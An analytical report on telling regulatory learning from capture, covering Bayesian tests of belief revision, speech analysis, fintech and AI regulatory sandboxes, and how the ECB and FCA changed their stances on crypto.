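Nobody could repeat the rotation study on frontier AI. Suppose two assessors took turns rating ten developers once a year, and their ratings showed the same gap and the same variation as those of state and federal bank examiners. A researcher would need about 340 ratings, which would take 34 years to collect, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual level of statistical significance. An AI assessor could therefore be consistently too lenient for decades without a study detecting it.

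The bank evidence also comes mostly from small firms. The average bank at the start of the rotation study had well under $200 million in assets, and the largest US banks were never in the rotation. A frontier developer has more in common with the largest banks, and the evidence on their supervision is less encouraging. CSBS cites the minutes of an FDIC board meeting in November 2008, when Citigroup's liquidity was still rated 3 although its federal supervisor was close to having to shut its national banks. The head of that agency explained that the rating anticipated the rescue the board was about to approve. CSBS had an obvious interest in embarrassing federal supervisors, but the example shows how a rating can reflect what a government intends to do about a firm.

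The finding about local unemployment probably matters more for AI than those about careers. A government that relies on a few AI companies for investment, or for a lead over rival countries, gives its assessors a similar reason to avoid bad news, even if the companies never ask them to. Assessors would feel this pressure less if they answered to a different government, or if their budget and mandate did not depend on the industry's growth.

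The reassuring results about the revolving door may not apply to AI. A bank examiner who offends one bank can still find work at thousands of others, but an AI assessor who offends one frontier developer may lose a large share of future job offers. Because there are so few statistics on harm from AI, an assessment also depends more on whether the assessor trusts the people in charge, which leaves more room for cultural capture.

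## How to tell learning from lobbying in a changed judgement

Suppose an agency has overseen a technology for ten years, has met monthly with the companies that make it, and now thinks the technology is less dangerous than before. The agency may have learned from experience, or the companies may have won it over. An observation helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other, and a softer view after long contact is likely under both.

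Outsiders can examine which news led an agency to change its judgement, when and how far the judgement changed, whether similar agencies changed theirs too, and whether the new judgement proved accurate. These tests require less than Carpenter and Moss's standards for proving capture because they assess only how well the evidence explains the change, regardless of what the industry intended.

### Which news moves an agency, and when

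An agency that is learning should respond as much to bad news as to good news of the same strength, but percentage points are a misleading way to compare the two responses. Suppose an agency puts the chance that a product is dangerous at 20%. Evidence of safety that halves the odds should lower that figure by 9 points, to 11%. Equally strong evidence of danger should double the odds and raise the figure by 13 points, to 33%. An agency that moved 9 points in both cases would be underreacting to the bad news, even though the two changes look equal.

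The people Vivalt and Coville tested gave more weight to good news than to bad, even though no company had lobbied them about the invented results, so a lopsided response is not by itself proof of lobbying. A fairer benchmark would be how the agency's own officials respond to news about a product whose makers never contact them.

The timing of a change can also point to its cause. A revision soon after an accident or a new test result suggests learning, while one soon after an election or a court ruling suggests that the agency has changed its stance but perhaps not its assessment. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a study of the US Patent and Trademark Office, finds that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other prospective employers. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners,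 and weaker in recessions. Learning is a poor explanation for this pattern, because an examiner's knowledge of a firm's inventions should not depend on how much the firm is hiring.

Timing is less useful for judging the effect of lobbying campaigns. Companies have most reason to approach an agency when new evidence favours them, so the evidence and the campaign may appear in the same month. An agency may also have been softening its position for years before a campaign began, and an outsider who looks only at what happened afterwards would overestimate the campaign's effect.

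### How large a change the evidence allows

Outsiders who know what evidence an agency had can estimate how much its judgement should have changed. The quiet decade, for example, justified a fall from 10% to 6.3%. If the judgement fell much further, something besides that evidence affected it. The cause could still be an ordinary mistake, because calm years are weak evidence and Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak evidence.

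Probability theory also sets some limits for outsiders who do not know the evidence. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explains them in a May 2023 essay about AI risk. People should never think it more than 50% likely that the probability they give something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If a regulator put a risk at 10% but thought it had a 60% chance of later raising that estimate to 20%, its average future estimate would be at least 12%, so its current estimate should already be higher than 10%.

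These limits are much more useful for detecting sudden alarm than complacency. A regulator whose belief in a danger falls from 10% to 1% has raised its belief in safety only from 90% to 99%. By the same reasoning, an honest regulator could have up to a 91% chance (90 divided by 99) of making this shift at some point. Anyone who suspects an agency has softened its judgement too far therefore has to find out what evidence it saw.

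### Comparing agencies and checking the outcome

If two agencies have the same evidence but different amounts of contact with industry, a gap between their judgements suggests that the contact matters. State and federal bank examiners came close to this design by taking turns assessing the same banks, but few other agencies do this. Two agencies may also disagree only because they started from different beliefs. Vivalt and Coville suspect that their policymakers began more optimistic than their researchers because the two groups had previously seen different evidence. Comparisons between agencies should therefore include how much each agency revises its views, as well as the views themselves.

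Contact with a company can inform an agency as well as influence it. An agency that meets a company every month may be more relaxed about its risks because it has seen more test results. One way to check is to give every document the agency's team received to a second team that has no contact with the company. If the second team reaches the same view, the documents probably explain it, rather than friendship or the hope of a job. But this check would not expose selective disclosure, because a one-sided file can mislead both teams.

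Later events sometimes show whose judgement was better. In the patent study, the patents that examiners granted to their future employers had broader claims than others, but later patents cited them less often, a common sign of lower quality. If the examiners had favoured these firms because they recognised better inventions, the patents should have been at least as good as the rest. The result is better evidence of how the examiners decided than of what they believed, though, since an examiner may have known that an application was weak and granted it anyway.

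Judgements about rare disasters can't be checked this way within a reasonable time. A regulator that put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1% would expect a 99% chance of a decade without one, and a regulator that put it at 1% would still expect a 90% chance. Strict rules may also prevent the accident that would have shown a worried regulator was right.

### Why honest revisions are unpredictable on average

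The limits on doubling come from a more general property of Bayes' rule. Let p(t) be a regulator's belief at time t that a technology is dangerous. If the regulator follows the rule, then

E[p(t+1)] = p(t)

where E is the average over everything the regulator might learn next, given what it knows now. If a regulator at 10% expected to be at 5% next year on average, it would already have reason to lower its estimate.

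A regulator may still be able to predict which way it will probably revise its belief. Suppose again that a test detects a dangerous technology 80% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe one 5% of the time. If the regulator starts with a 10% belief that the technology is dangerous, it has an 87.5% chance of seeing a clean result, which would lower that belief to 2.3%, and a 12.5% chance of seeing an alarm, which would raise it to 64%. The regulator will probably be reassured, but its expected belief after the test is still exactly 10%, because the small chance of a large rise offsets the large chance of a small fall.

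Carlsmith concludes that people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to worry less over time, and that growing steadily more worried would be a warning sign. He allows an exception for a small risk that depends on a likely event. Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that companies will build a very powerful kind of AI, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if they do, which makes the overall risk 4%. The regulator will probably see the AI built and raise its estimate to 5%, but it might instead learn that nobody can build it and lower its estimate to zero.

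A regulator can therefore grow steadily less worried while learning honestly. Researchers need to test whether its changes in judgement were predictable, on average, from anything it knew beforehand, including its schedule of meetings. An official who expects, on average, to be less worried after next month's meeting with a company should be less worried already. If an agency's estimate of risk regularly falls further when it has more company meetings scheduled, the agency is not allowing for what companies tend to say in them.

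This test can catch selective disclosure even when every fact is genuine. In the earlier example, a firm that ran ten tests almost always had three passes to show, and a regulator that took them at face value moved from 50% to 77%. Because this would happen nearly every time, the regulator's average future belief would be about 77%, well above the 50% it started with.

### Comparing movement with certainty

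Outsiders who cannot see the evidence or the diary can still check whether an official's beliefs fluctuate too much. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, build a test from two quantities. The movement of a belief is the sum of its squared changes:

movement = Σ [p(t+1) − p(t)]²

The uncertainty of a probability judgement p(t) is p(t) × [1 − p(t)], which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If someone follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement in their judgement over any period equals the expected fall in its uncertainty. People who keep changing their minds for good reasons should therefore, on average, get closer to an answer.

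The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals

[2p(t) − 1] × [p(t) − p(t+1)]

The regulator already knows the first bracket at time t, and the second averages zero because the expected future belief equals the present one. In the example of the test with clean results and alarms, the average squared change is 0.042. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.090 to an average of 0.048.

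Now suppose an agency's belief in a danger goes from 30% to 40%, back to 30%, to 40% again and back to 30%. Each change of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the movement, for a total of 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, at both the start and the end, so the four changes have not reduced it.

This path proves nothing by itself, because an honest agency could have received four weak pieces of evidence that happened to point alternately in opposite directions. The two quantities need to match only on average. For a single path that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin estimate that an honest person's movement would exceed about 1.3 at most 5% of the time. An agency would need 130 revisions of ten points each to reach that figure.

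Researchers can do better by pooling many independent paths. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 as a rule of thumb, which would take 75 paths like the one above, or 300 ten-point revisions. One-point revisions add only 0.0001 each, so researchers would need 30,000 of them. Beliefs about rare catastrophes mostly change by small amounts, so the test is impractical for the cases that matter most in AI. Also, if agencies all watch the same few AI companies, their paths are not independent.

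Augenblick and Rabin analysed a forecasting project in which 3,408 volunteers gave 593,218 probability estimates for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than their falling uncertainty justified. Volunteers who changed their estimates too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half, so this seems to be a lasting personal habit. Lobbying is unlikely to explain the volunteers' excess movement, so the same pattern in regulators' judgements would not show that they had been lobbied.

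Augenblick and Rabin also simulated people who made different errors and compared their test with a simpler one that checks whether the average change in belief is zero. The table shows how often each test detected the error in 100 paths. Both tests wrongly flagged honest people 5% of the time.

| Simulated error | Movement test | Average-change test |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting too much to new evidence | 62% | 3% |
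| Reacting too little to new evidence | 63% | 8% |
| Partly forgetting earlier evidence | 70% | 3% |
| Starting at 60% when 50% was right | 6% | 52% |

Lobbying that steadily pulls an agency towards leniency should move its judgements in one direction, and Augenblick and Rabin expect the average-change test to be better at detecting that kind of movement. But people who start out too worried and then learn properly also become less worried on average, as the last row of the table shows. If most AI regulators became less worried together, the test could not tell whether companies had influenced them or they had all begun with exaggerated fears.

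A slow, steady shift in a single agency's judgement is especially hard to fault. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he commits a gaffe. Each day without one makes victory slightly more likely, so an honest observer can become certain through many tiny steps, with almost no total movement when movement is measured as the sum of squared changes in belief. A regulator becomes reassured in the same way as years pass without trouble.

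One advantage of the movement test over checking accuracy is that it can reveal when someone neglects earlier evidence. Someone who forgot everything except the latest piece of evidence could still be well calibrated, meaning that events they called 80% likely happened 80% of the time. But their beliefs would keep jumping without settling, and the movement test would detect this. An agency with a good forecasting record may similarly be neglecting much of what it once knew.

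### Inferring judgements from speeches

These calculations need probabilities, which regulators rarely publish. A published rating or an estimate of expected losses is not enough. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be likely for an honest person, unless we also know how uncertain that person was. Random errors in measuring beliefs also create false movement. If an outsider's estimates of an agency's belief had errors with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the errors would add an average of 0.02 to the measured movement at each step, twice as much as a real ten-point revision.

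Researchers often use officials' speeches instead. Kansoy's *Central Bank Communication and CBDC Implementation* tests how well speeches predict what central banks do about central bank digital currencies (CBDCs), which, unlike bitcoin, would be official money issued by the central bank. Kansoy scored 15,906 speeches from 122 jurisdictions, given between 2015 and 2025, for the strongest commitment they expressed, from 0 for no mention of a CBDC, through awareness, research and development, to 4 for a launch.

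Kansoy scored every speech with both a keyword search and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When the search found nothing but the model found a commitment, often because the speaker had used a project name such as "digital euro", he kept the model's score. Otherwise he averaged the two and rounded down. In a check of 100 speeches, the result matched a human coder's score exactly 84% of the time and was within one point 94% of the time. But it missed 29% of the speeches in which the coder found any commitment (5 of 17, inferred from the percentages). Most speeches do not mention the subject, so overall agreement can be high even if many of the speeches that do mention it are scored wrongly.

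Kansoy then compared the scores with how far projects for a publicly available CBDC had progressed across 82 countries. He capped the scores at the research level so announcements of a pilot or launch would not count as predictions. The table shows how much one extra point of commitment raised the estimated chance that a project would later be at an advanced stage, such as a pilot or a launch.

| What the model allowed for | Increase in the chance of an advanced stage |
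|---|---|
| Country characteristics only | 3.7 percentage points |
| Also the year | 1.4 points |
| Also the project's earlier stage | 0.4 points |

The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Central banks around the world talked about digital currencies in the same years, and those already running advanced projects mostly continued them. Once the model accounted for both, stated commitment explained little more. The average commitment score fell by 43% between 2022 and 2025, while the projects changed much more slowly.

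Kansoy's explanation is that talking about a digital currency takes little effort and makes a central bank look modern, whereas building one brings financial, legal and political risks. The speakers may still have been sincere, because a central bank can want a digital currency but lack the legal power to issue it. Speeches that stressed legal obstacles were associated with less progress, although stalled projects may also have led officials to talk about the law. The evidence on changes within countries is thin because it includes only 18 moves from research to an advanced stage.

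Speeches are more informative about monetary policy than about digital currencies. *Mapping the Space of Central Bankers' Ideas* (Park, Perez-Cruz and Shin, 2025) cites research in which language models trained on central bank documents predicted monetary policy surprises. Central banks use their words to guide financial markets, so they have a reason to mean what they say about interest rates. A speech about the dangers of AI usually commits a regulator to very little, and in that respect resembles a speech about digital currencies. If AI regulators everywhere sound calmer in the same year, they may be following a change in international discussion, so researchers should compare each agency with others in that year.

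The method used to analyse speeches can also discard useful evidence. Park and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, mapped the topics of 19,742 speeches. Older methods count positive and negative words, which is transparent but ignores context. Park and colleagues instead had OpenAI's GPT-4o reduce each speech to bullet points, leaving out greetings, acknowledgements and disclaimers, before another model turned the bullet points into numbers. This suits a map of topics, but a researcher studying how worried an official was might need the qualifications that a summary omits.

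Their collection contains speeches by about 1,000 officials, and 478 of the speeches are by Jean-Claude Trichet, a former president of the European Central Bank. When a prolific speaker leaves, an institution's average tone can change even if nobody there has changed their mind. If an incoming government appoints the successor, the new tone may reflect political direction, which a researcher who scored only the institution's average could mistake for learning or the effect of lobbying.

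## What regulators learned from fintech sandboxes

Regulators can also gather evidence themselves through regulatory sandboxes, which let them watch a new product in use, usually by real customers, before it reaches the wider market. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees the conduct of UK financial firms, opened the first sandbox to applications in June 2016. The legal scholar Hilary Allen reports in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that more than 50 countries have followed. Sandboxes are meant to help firms bring new products to market and to teach regulators about those products. The second aim makes them a good place to look for officials who learn from an industry while working closely with it.

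### From application to final report

To enter the sandbox, a firm must meet the five conditions in the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*. The product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely new, benefit consumers and be ready for testing, and the firm must need the sandbox to test it. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* promises a first check within about three weeks and a decision by a panel of senior officials 8 to 12 weeks later.

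The FCA can learn what firms plan to sell even from applications it rejects. Its 2026 report, *Innovation Insights*, counts 194 applications in 2025 to the sandbox and a related advice service, Innovation Pathways. Of these, 31% involved AI. Such figures show where new risks might arise, but not how large they are.

The conditions also limit what the FCA can observe later. Possible harm to consumers or the financial system counts against an application, as does having a large compliance staff. The FCA therefore mostly tests products that already look fairly safe, from small companies. In 2025, 87% of applicants were start-ups with fewer than ten employees. The FCA has also become more selective. It accepted 172 of 629 applications (27%) up to the end of 2023, but only 14 of 142 (about 10%) in the year to March 2026, though some of the latest decisions may still have been pending, according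 to the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026). A lack of harm in the sandbox is therefore weak evidence that the riskier products the FCA turned away would be safe.

Each successful applicant spends about four weeks working with a case officer on a test plan that sets out objectives, limits and success criteria. Agreeing the criteria in advance guards against one kind of selective disclosure, because the firm cannot run the test first and then decide which results count. Advance agreement does not help with trials the firm ran before applying, and the FCA looks favourably on firms that have already done some testing.

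Most start-ups also need a restricted authorisation, a licence to serve only as many customers as the plan allows. The FCA can waive a rule, give guidance on how the rules apply, or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action.

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes the safeguards used in the sandbox's first year. Every firm needed a plan for ending its test at any point with minimal harm to customers. Many firms that sent money abroad through a digital currency had to guarantee full refunds if the money went missing. Firms offering automated financial advice usually had a qualified adviser check the software's recommendations.

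The FCA learned about risk from these tests. One firm sent pounds to South Africa through a digital currency in under an hour and more cheaply than its competitors, but the FCA observed unpredictable transfer times, volatile currency prices and a shortage of exchanges. The advisers' checks could have been even more informative, because each correction is an error that the FCA can count without a customer being harmed. The FCA did not publish the number of corrections.

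However, safeguards hide part of the danger. If an adviser checks every recommendation, the test measures how well the software and the adviser perform together, but the firm may later sell the software alone.

After about six months of testing, the firm has three months to send in a final report. If the test went well, the firm can apply for a full licence. The firm writes the report itself, although the case officer has followed the test and can spot large omissions. The FCA promises not to share a firm's information outside the agency unless the firm consents or the law requires it, so outside researchers may never see the results.

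Some start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance or run a trading venue never got to run a test in the FCA's sandbox, because they struggled to meet the capital requirements even on a small scale. The FCA therefore learned least about the activities for which it requires the most capital, including some where a firm's failure could do the most damage.

### What researchers have measured

The FCA judged the first year a success. Three-quarters of the first group of firms completed their tests. Of those, about 90% were moving towards a wider launch and at least 40% had attracted investment. The FCA also reported that every test had followed the standard consumer safeguards and that one firm had used its exit plan because too few customers signed up. None of this shows whether the FCA had become more accurate at judging risk.

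Independent research has mostly measured success the same way. Cornelli and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that UK firms that entered the sandbox then raised about 15% more capital than firms that did not, and were 50% more likely to raise any. As Allen points out, the economists do not rule out that investors treated selection as a "stamp of approval". They also caution that their results do not show that sandboxes benefit society overall.

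Being in the sandbox can look like a stamp of approval, which is a concern because the FCA publishes a firm's name when testing begins. Investors can therefore learn that a firm is in the sandbox months before anyone knows how its product performed.

Fahy (2022), in *Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation*, asked firms why they might want to take part in a sandbox. From a list of 520 UK fintech firms and some further contacts, Fahy collected 36 questionnaires and 21 interviews with senior managers, 15 of them from current or former participants.

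| Reason for applying | Interviews, out of 21 | Questionnaires, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, convenience or free advice | 13 | 6 |
| Making sure the firm complies with the law | 13 | 12 |
| The firm's reputation | 10 | 8 |
| Reducing risks to customers | Not reported | 16 |
| Helping the FCA make policy | 2 | Not reported |
| Influencing policy | 0 | 6 |

The samples are small, and the two methods gave conflicting results on several of the firms' reasons. But only two of the managers interviewed wanted to help the FCA make policy, so most firms seem to see the regulator's learning as a by-product.

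Managers told Fahy that everyone knows the FCA does not endorse the products in its sandbox, but they also said that a firm's acceptance reassured investors and business partners, some of whom had pressed the firm to apply. Fahy calls this "pseudo-credentialisation". It especially attracted firms whose products needed no licence, because they had no other way to show official approval.

Fahy is partly reassured because a firm that gains credibility from the FCA needs the FCA to remain credible, and so has a reason not to bias the agency's decisions. This incentive protects the public only if investors would notice when the FCA became too lenient. Fahy also accepts that managers may not want to admit that they hope to influence a regulator.

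The most direct evidence on what regulators learned comes from a 2019 survey by the World Bank and CGAP, a partnership that promotes access to financial services for poor people. They contacted regulators in almost 50 countries, and CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* reports the first 28 replies. Half of these regulators said they had changed rules in connection with sandbox tests "and similar initiatives". But when CGAP examined public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes, it found little evidence that sandboxes had led to formal rule changes.

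Both findings could be right. Some regulators may have been thinking of other schemes, such as innovation hubs, where firms ask for advice without running a test. The average hub in the survey accepted 170 applications, compared with 13 for the average sandbox. CGAP adds that sandboxes may change how officials interpret existing rules, or may take longer to have an effect. A new rule does not show that a regulator has revised its risk assessment, or that any revision was correct.

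### The critics and the FCA's answer

Allen doubts that regulators learn much from sandboxes. Firms volunteer for them, so officials do not see firms whose products already comply with the law or firms that claim the law does not apply to them. Officials could also learn a good deal from informal conversations. Allen cites a 2019 report, written partly for a UN special advocate on inclusive finance, which found that regulators could settle most questions without a live test. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for the report had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need.

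Allen also worries that an agency may become a "cheerleader" for a firm it has picked for its sandbox, because it bears some responsibility for the firm's success. It may then accept the firm's account of a complicated technology and be reluctant to share what it learns with other regulators. These are plausible routes to information capture and cultural capture, but Allen does not document a case in which they changed a regulator's risk assessment. In Fahy's interviews, firms that had been through the sandbox tended to find the FCA more flexible than they had expected. This could mean that officials had come to understand the products or that they had become too fond of the firms.

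In a better-documented example, Canadian securities regulators used sandboxes to work out how to regulate crypto trading platforms. Sarro (2025), in *Sandbox Fictions*, credits this approach with reducing the largest danger to customers, that a platform steals or loses their assets. The regulators had also hoped to spot new dangers early, but mostly did not. Apart from that largest danger, they tended to act only on risks that resembled ones they knew from traditional securities, or after customers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention.

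The Canadian platforms also never fully left the sandbox. When Sarro wrote, 19 of them were operating under individual waivers, whose terms sometimes differed without public explanation. Allen explains that the platforms still could not comply with the ordinary rules when their trials ended. The regulators had to choose between extending the exemptions and closing businesses that by then had employees and customers. A sandbox can therefore make it harder for regulators to act on bad news, even when they understand it.

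The FCA maintains that it learns from its sandbox. In 2017 it wrote that tests informed its supervision and policymaking, and *Innovation Insights* adds that working with firms gives it "a sharper view of where safeguards may need to evolve". One of its examples is Count Finance, which tested an app that gives fully automated financial advice. The FCA writes that the test allowed it to explore the risks of such advice, but it does not report what it concluded or what it had believed beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell how much it learned.

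The FCA has a stronger answer to the charge of cheerleading, because it tells firms not to apply if they are "seeking endorsement" and accepted only 13% of sandbox applications in 2025. It also plans to test more firms in groups, as it has begun to do with stablecoins, to collect comparable evidence on how a proposed policy works in practice. This should teach it more than unrelated trials would.

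However, the FCA also presents these services as part of a strategy to support growth and keep the UK competitive. Officials who must both promote and assess an industry have a reason to prefer good news. Sarro suggests that regulators stop treating innovation as a goal in itself and use sandboxes to test new ways of achieving their ordinary aims, such as protecting consumers.

### Sandboxes for AI

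The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, which it may run jointly with other countries. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. *MARLA* (2026) notes that the Act lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the sandboxes' objectives. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI, may also open an EU-level sandbox with priority for smaller firms.

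Most duties for stand-alone high-risk AI systems now begin on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have four months to learn from it before those duties apply.

The procedure resembles the FCA's, with an agreed plan, a supervised test and an exit report. *Article 58* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires sandboxes to support the development of tools for measuring qualities such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Regulators could keep using these tools after the firms leave.

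Other provisions may hinder learning. Under the rules on exit reports, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, authorities that later check whether a product complies with the Act must take its exit report "positively into account", which makes the stamp of approval partly official. The Commission may read an exit report only if the company agrees. Companies with poor results have the most reason to refuse, so the Commission could receive a flattering selection of reports even if every national authority ran its tests honestly.

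The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some countries may give their sandboxes fewer resources than others and that companies may choose the less stringent sandboxes. Since participation has the same legal effect throughout the EU, a company would lose nothing by choosing a less stringent one. US banks have a similar choice between state and federal supervisors. Common EU rules could narrow the differences. The Commission had drafted some by March 2026, when the EU's data protection supervisor commented on them (EDPS, 2026).

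In the UK, AI firms can apply to the FCA's ordinary sandbox or to its newer Supercharged Sandbox, which provides data, computing power and AI tools for developing products. The first round took 23 of 132 applicants and ran for five months, according to *Inside the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox Showcase* (2026), by the technology vendor NayaOne. Trials on shared data can measure how often a system makes mistakes without exposing customers to them, but they cannot show how customers would react to its advice.

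US sandboxes have mostly come from the states. Laws passed in Utah in 2024 and Texas in 2025 let companies test AI products with relief from some state rules. A 2024 Senate bill proposed a federal scheme for AI in financial services. Earlier state schemes attracted few firms. Allen found that Arizona's fintech sandbox had one participant in April 2025 and 13 former ones from the previous five years.

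Allen considers the fintech record too weak to justify AI sandboxes that relax legal protections. Part of the argument is that generative AI is unreliable, and some of the evidence for that is now out of date, such as a model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry". The objections about unrepresentative firms and overly close relationships do not depend on how capable the technology is.

### Harms that a small test can miss

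The size of a test limits what a regulator can learn from it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a product is dangerous, and watches 500 customers use it. Suppose a safe product would harm nobody. The table shows what the regulator should believe if none of the 500 is harmed.

| If dangerous, the product harms | Chance that the test reveals the danger | Belief that the product is dangerous after a clean test |
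|---|---|---|
| 1 customer in 50 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| 1 customer in 500 | 63% | 3.9% |
| 1 customer in 10,000 | 5% | 9.6% |
| Nobody until a million people use it | 0% | 10% |

Small tests are good for finding common problems that show up quickly, such as failed payments, confusing contracts or bad advice. With AI, they could reveal that a recruitment tool often rejects qualified women or that a chatbot regularly misstates a bank's terms.

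A six-month sandbox test is too short to reveal slower harms, because most bad loans will not yet have defaulted and most savers will not have retired. Other harms appear only when a product is widely used. Few criminals would bother to attack a stablecoin with 500 holders, and a run on it would not threaten the financial system. If many banks relied on the same AI model to decide when to sell assets, they might all sell at once, but a test at one bank would not reveal that risk.

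A sandbox would probably not reveal the worst dangers of frontier models either. A few hundred ordinary users are unlikely to include anyone trying to make a biological weapon, so a regulator would have to test directly whether a model could help make one.

Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, a firm would expand in steps. The FCA instead removes the sandbox's limit on customers altogether once a firm has its full licence, although ordinary supervision continues. In 2025 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks and insurers, opened a Scale-up Unit that began with six growing firms. The unit keeps officials in contact with firms at the stage when large-scale harms might first appear, but its stated purpose is to help the firms grow.

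## How regulators changed their minds about crypto

Crypto-assets reached millions of customers without the limits of a sandbox, so officials could watch their risks develop at full scale. The European Central Bank (ECB), the FCA and the US federal agencies all warned against crypto between 2018 and 2023, and all later made decisions that looked friendlier to it. Their statements help show whether they came to see crypto as less dangerous or changed course for other reasons.

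### The failures of 2022

In May 2022 the stablecoin TerraUSD fell from one dollar almost to zero. Holders could swap each token for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, a sister token. When they rushed to swap, the system created so much Luna that its price collapsed too. The fund behind TerraUSD was too small to stop the fall (Au, 2025, *Evolutions in the European Central Bank's Regulatory Stance Toward Cryptocurrencies*). In November FTX, the second-largest crypto exchange, went bankrupt with an estimated shortfall of $8 billion. It had used customers' money to rescue and buy other crypto firms.

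Both failures gave regulators good reason to worry more about customers' money. The evidence that crypto endangered banks was more mixed. No bank failed in the weeks after FTX's bankruptcy, but Silvergate, a Californian bank that served crypto companies, lost about two-thirds of its crypto deposits in the last quarter of 2022 and announced in March 2023 that it would close. Signature, which also had many crypto clients, failed days later. Trouble could also spread from banks to crypto. The stablecoin USDC briefly fell below 90 cents that month because its issuer had $3.3 billion in reserves at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed.

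### The European Central Bank and the digital euro

Au collected 146 ECB documents on crypto-assets and the digital euro from 2014 to 2025, including speeches, reports and letters, and coded their themes by hand. Au divides the ECB's approach into a hostile phase in 2018 and 2019, followed by a phase of "cooptation" from 2020.

In February 2018 Yves Mersch, a member of the ECB's executive board, argued that bitcoin had neither the material value of gold nor a trusted public issuer. He also mocked how slowly bitcoin payments went through. By May 2020 he was discussing a digital euro for the public. He said it could consist of tokens that circulated without a central ledger and kept users anonymous to the central bank, as cash does.

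The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, gave the official reasons that November. The pandemic had sped up the move to digital payments and private companies were creating new kinds of money, but the public could not yet use central bank money in digital form. Au suspects a deeper motive. The ECB depends on the public seeing it as necessary, and in one survey only 43% of people trusted it, while 42% did not. Borrowing popular features from stablecoins could help keep people using the ECB's money. If Au is right, the ECB acted out of concern for its own legitimacy, rather than because of regulatory learning or capture by industry.

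Au's quotations suggest that the ECB's assessment of the danger hardly changed. In May 2022 Fabio Panetta, another board member, said that crypto investors must be prepared to lose everything and that stablecoins could become "globally systemic". Au reads the phrase as recognition that stablecoins are useful, but central bankers use it for things whose failure could damage the whole financial system. After TerraUSD collapsed, Panetta said that without sound regulation stablecoins were stable only in name. In February 2024 two ECB officials, Ulrich Bindseil and Jürgen Schaaf, wrote that bitcoin's fair value was still zero. The bank therefore did not relax in response to bad news, and mainly changed what it planned to build.

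Several of Au's proposed causes also came too late to explain the change, which began in 2020. Inflation in the EU peaked in 2022, and the US court defeats that Au thinks warned the ECB against a crackdown came in 2023 and 2024. Average crypto ownership across EU countries fell from 5.1% in 2019 to 4.1% in 2020, then rose to 7.3% in 2021. The pandemic and Libra, a global currency that Facebook proposed in 2019, fit the timing better.

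Au also searched 576 weekly bitcoin prices for lasting changes in level or trend and found three upward breaks. Au argues that rising prices make it politically harder to suppress crypto. The relevant break came in November 2020, six months after Mersch's speech about tokens. Such searches can find false breaks when a price merely wanders, and Au's preliminary test could not rule that out for bitcoin.

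Kansoy's study of speeches showed that other central banks took up digital currencies in the same years, so a lack of trust in the ECB cannot be the whole explanation. Some of Au's evidence of outside pressure is also wrong. The United States never had the digital dollar that supposedly threatened the euro. The euro's share of international payments appeared to fall from about 36% to 14% in one month of 2023, probably because of a switch to figures that exclude payments within the euro area. Au also treats the EU's 2023 law on crypto-assets, MiCA, as a sign of ECB leniency, but the European Commission proposed that law, and the European Parliament and member states adopted it.

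The best evidence for Au's explanation is Panetta's objection, in December 2022, to stablecoin issuers keeping all their reserves at the central bank. He accepted that this could remove the risk to the reserves, but said it would be "tantamount to outsourcing the provision of central bank money". If the ECB had worried only about runs, it should have welcomed the idea. Panetta could still have had the public interest in mind, because people might move savings from ordinary banks into such tokens, leaving the banks with less to lend. Speeches cannot show which motive mattered more. Capture by crypto companies is a poor explanation, since they would have had little reason to want a public competitor.

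The ECB gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate whether its judgement changed by the right amount, but its accuracy is easier to check. In May 2020 an ECB report said the main dangers of stablecoins' reserves were a run and its effects on the wider financial system. TerraUSD suffered a run two years later. Mersch's view of bitcoin is harder to test, because a price of about $100,000 in December 2024 shows what buyers would pay but not whether bitcoin has intrinsic value.

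In October 2025 the ECB decided to continue preparing a digital euro. It aimed for a pilot in 2027 and a possible launch in 2029, if EU lawmakers passed the necessary legislation in 2026.

### Why the FCA banned crypto notes

The FCA published detailed reasons for banning some crypto products and for later lifting part of the ban, so outsiders can compare them. From 6 January 2021, it stopped firms selling crypto derivatives and exchange-traded notes to retail clients, who are mostly ordinary members of the public. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, and many use leverage, which multiplies gains and losses. Exchange-traded notes are debt securities that trade on an exchange and track the price of an asset such as bitcoin, usually without leverage.

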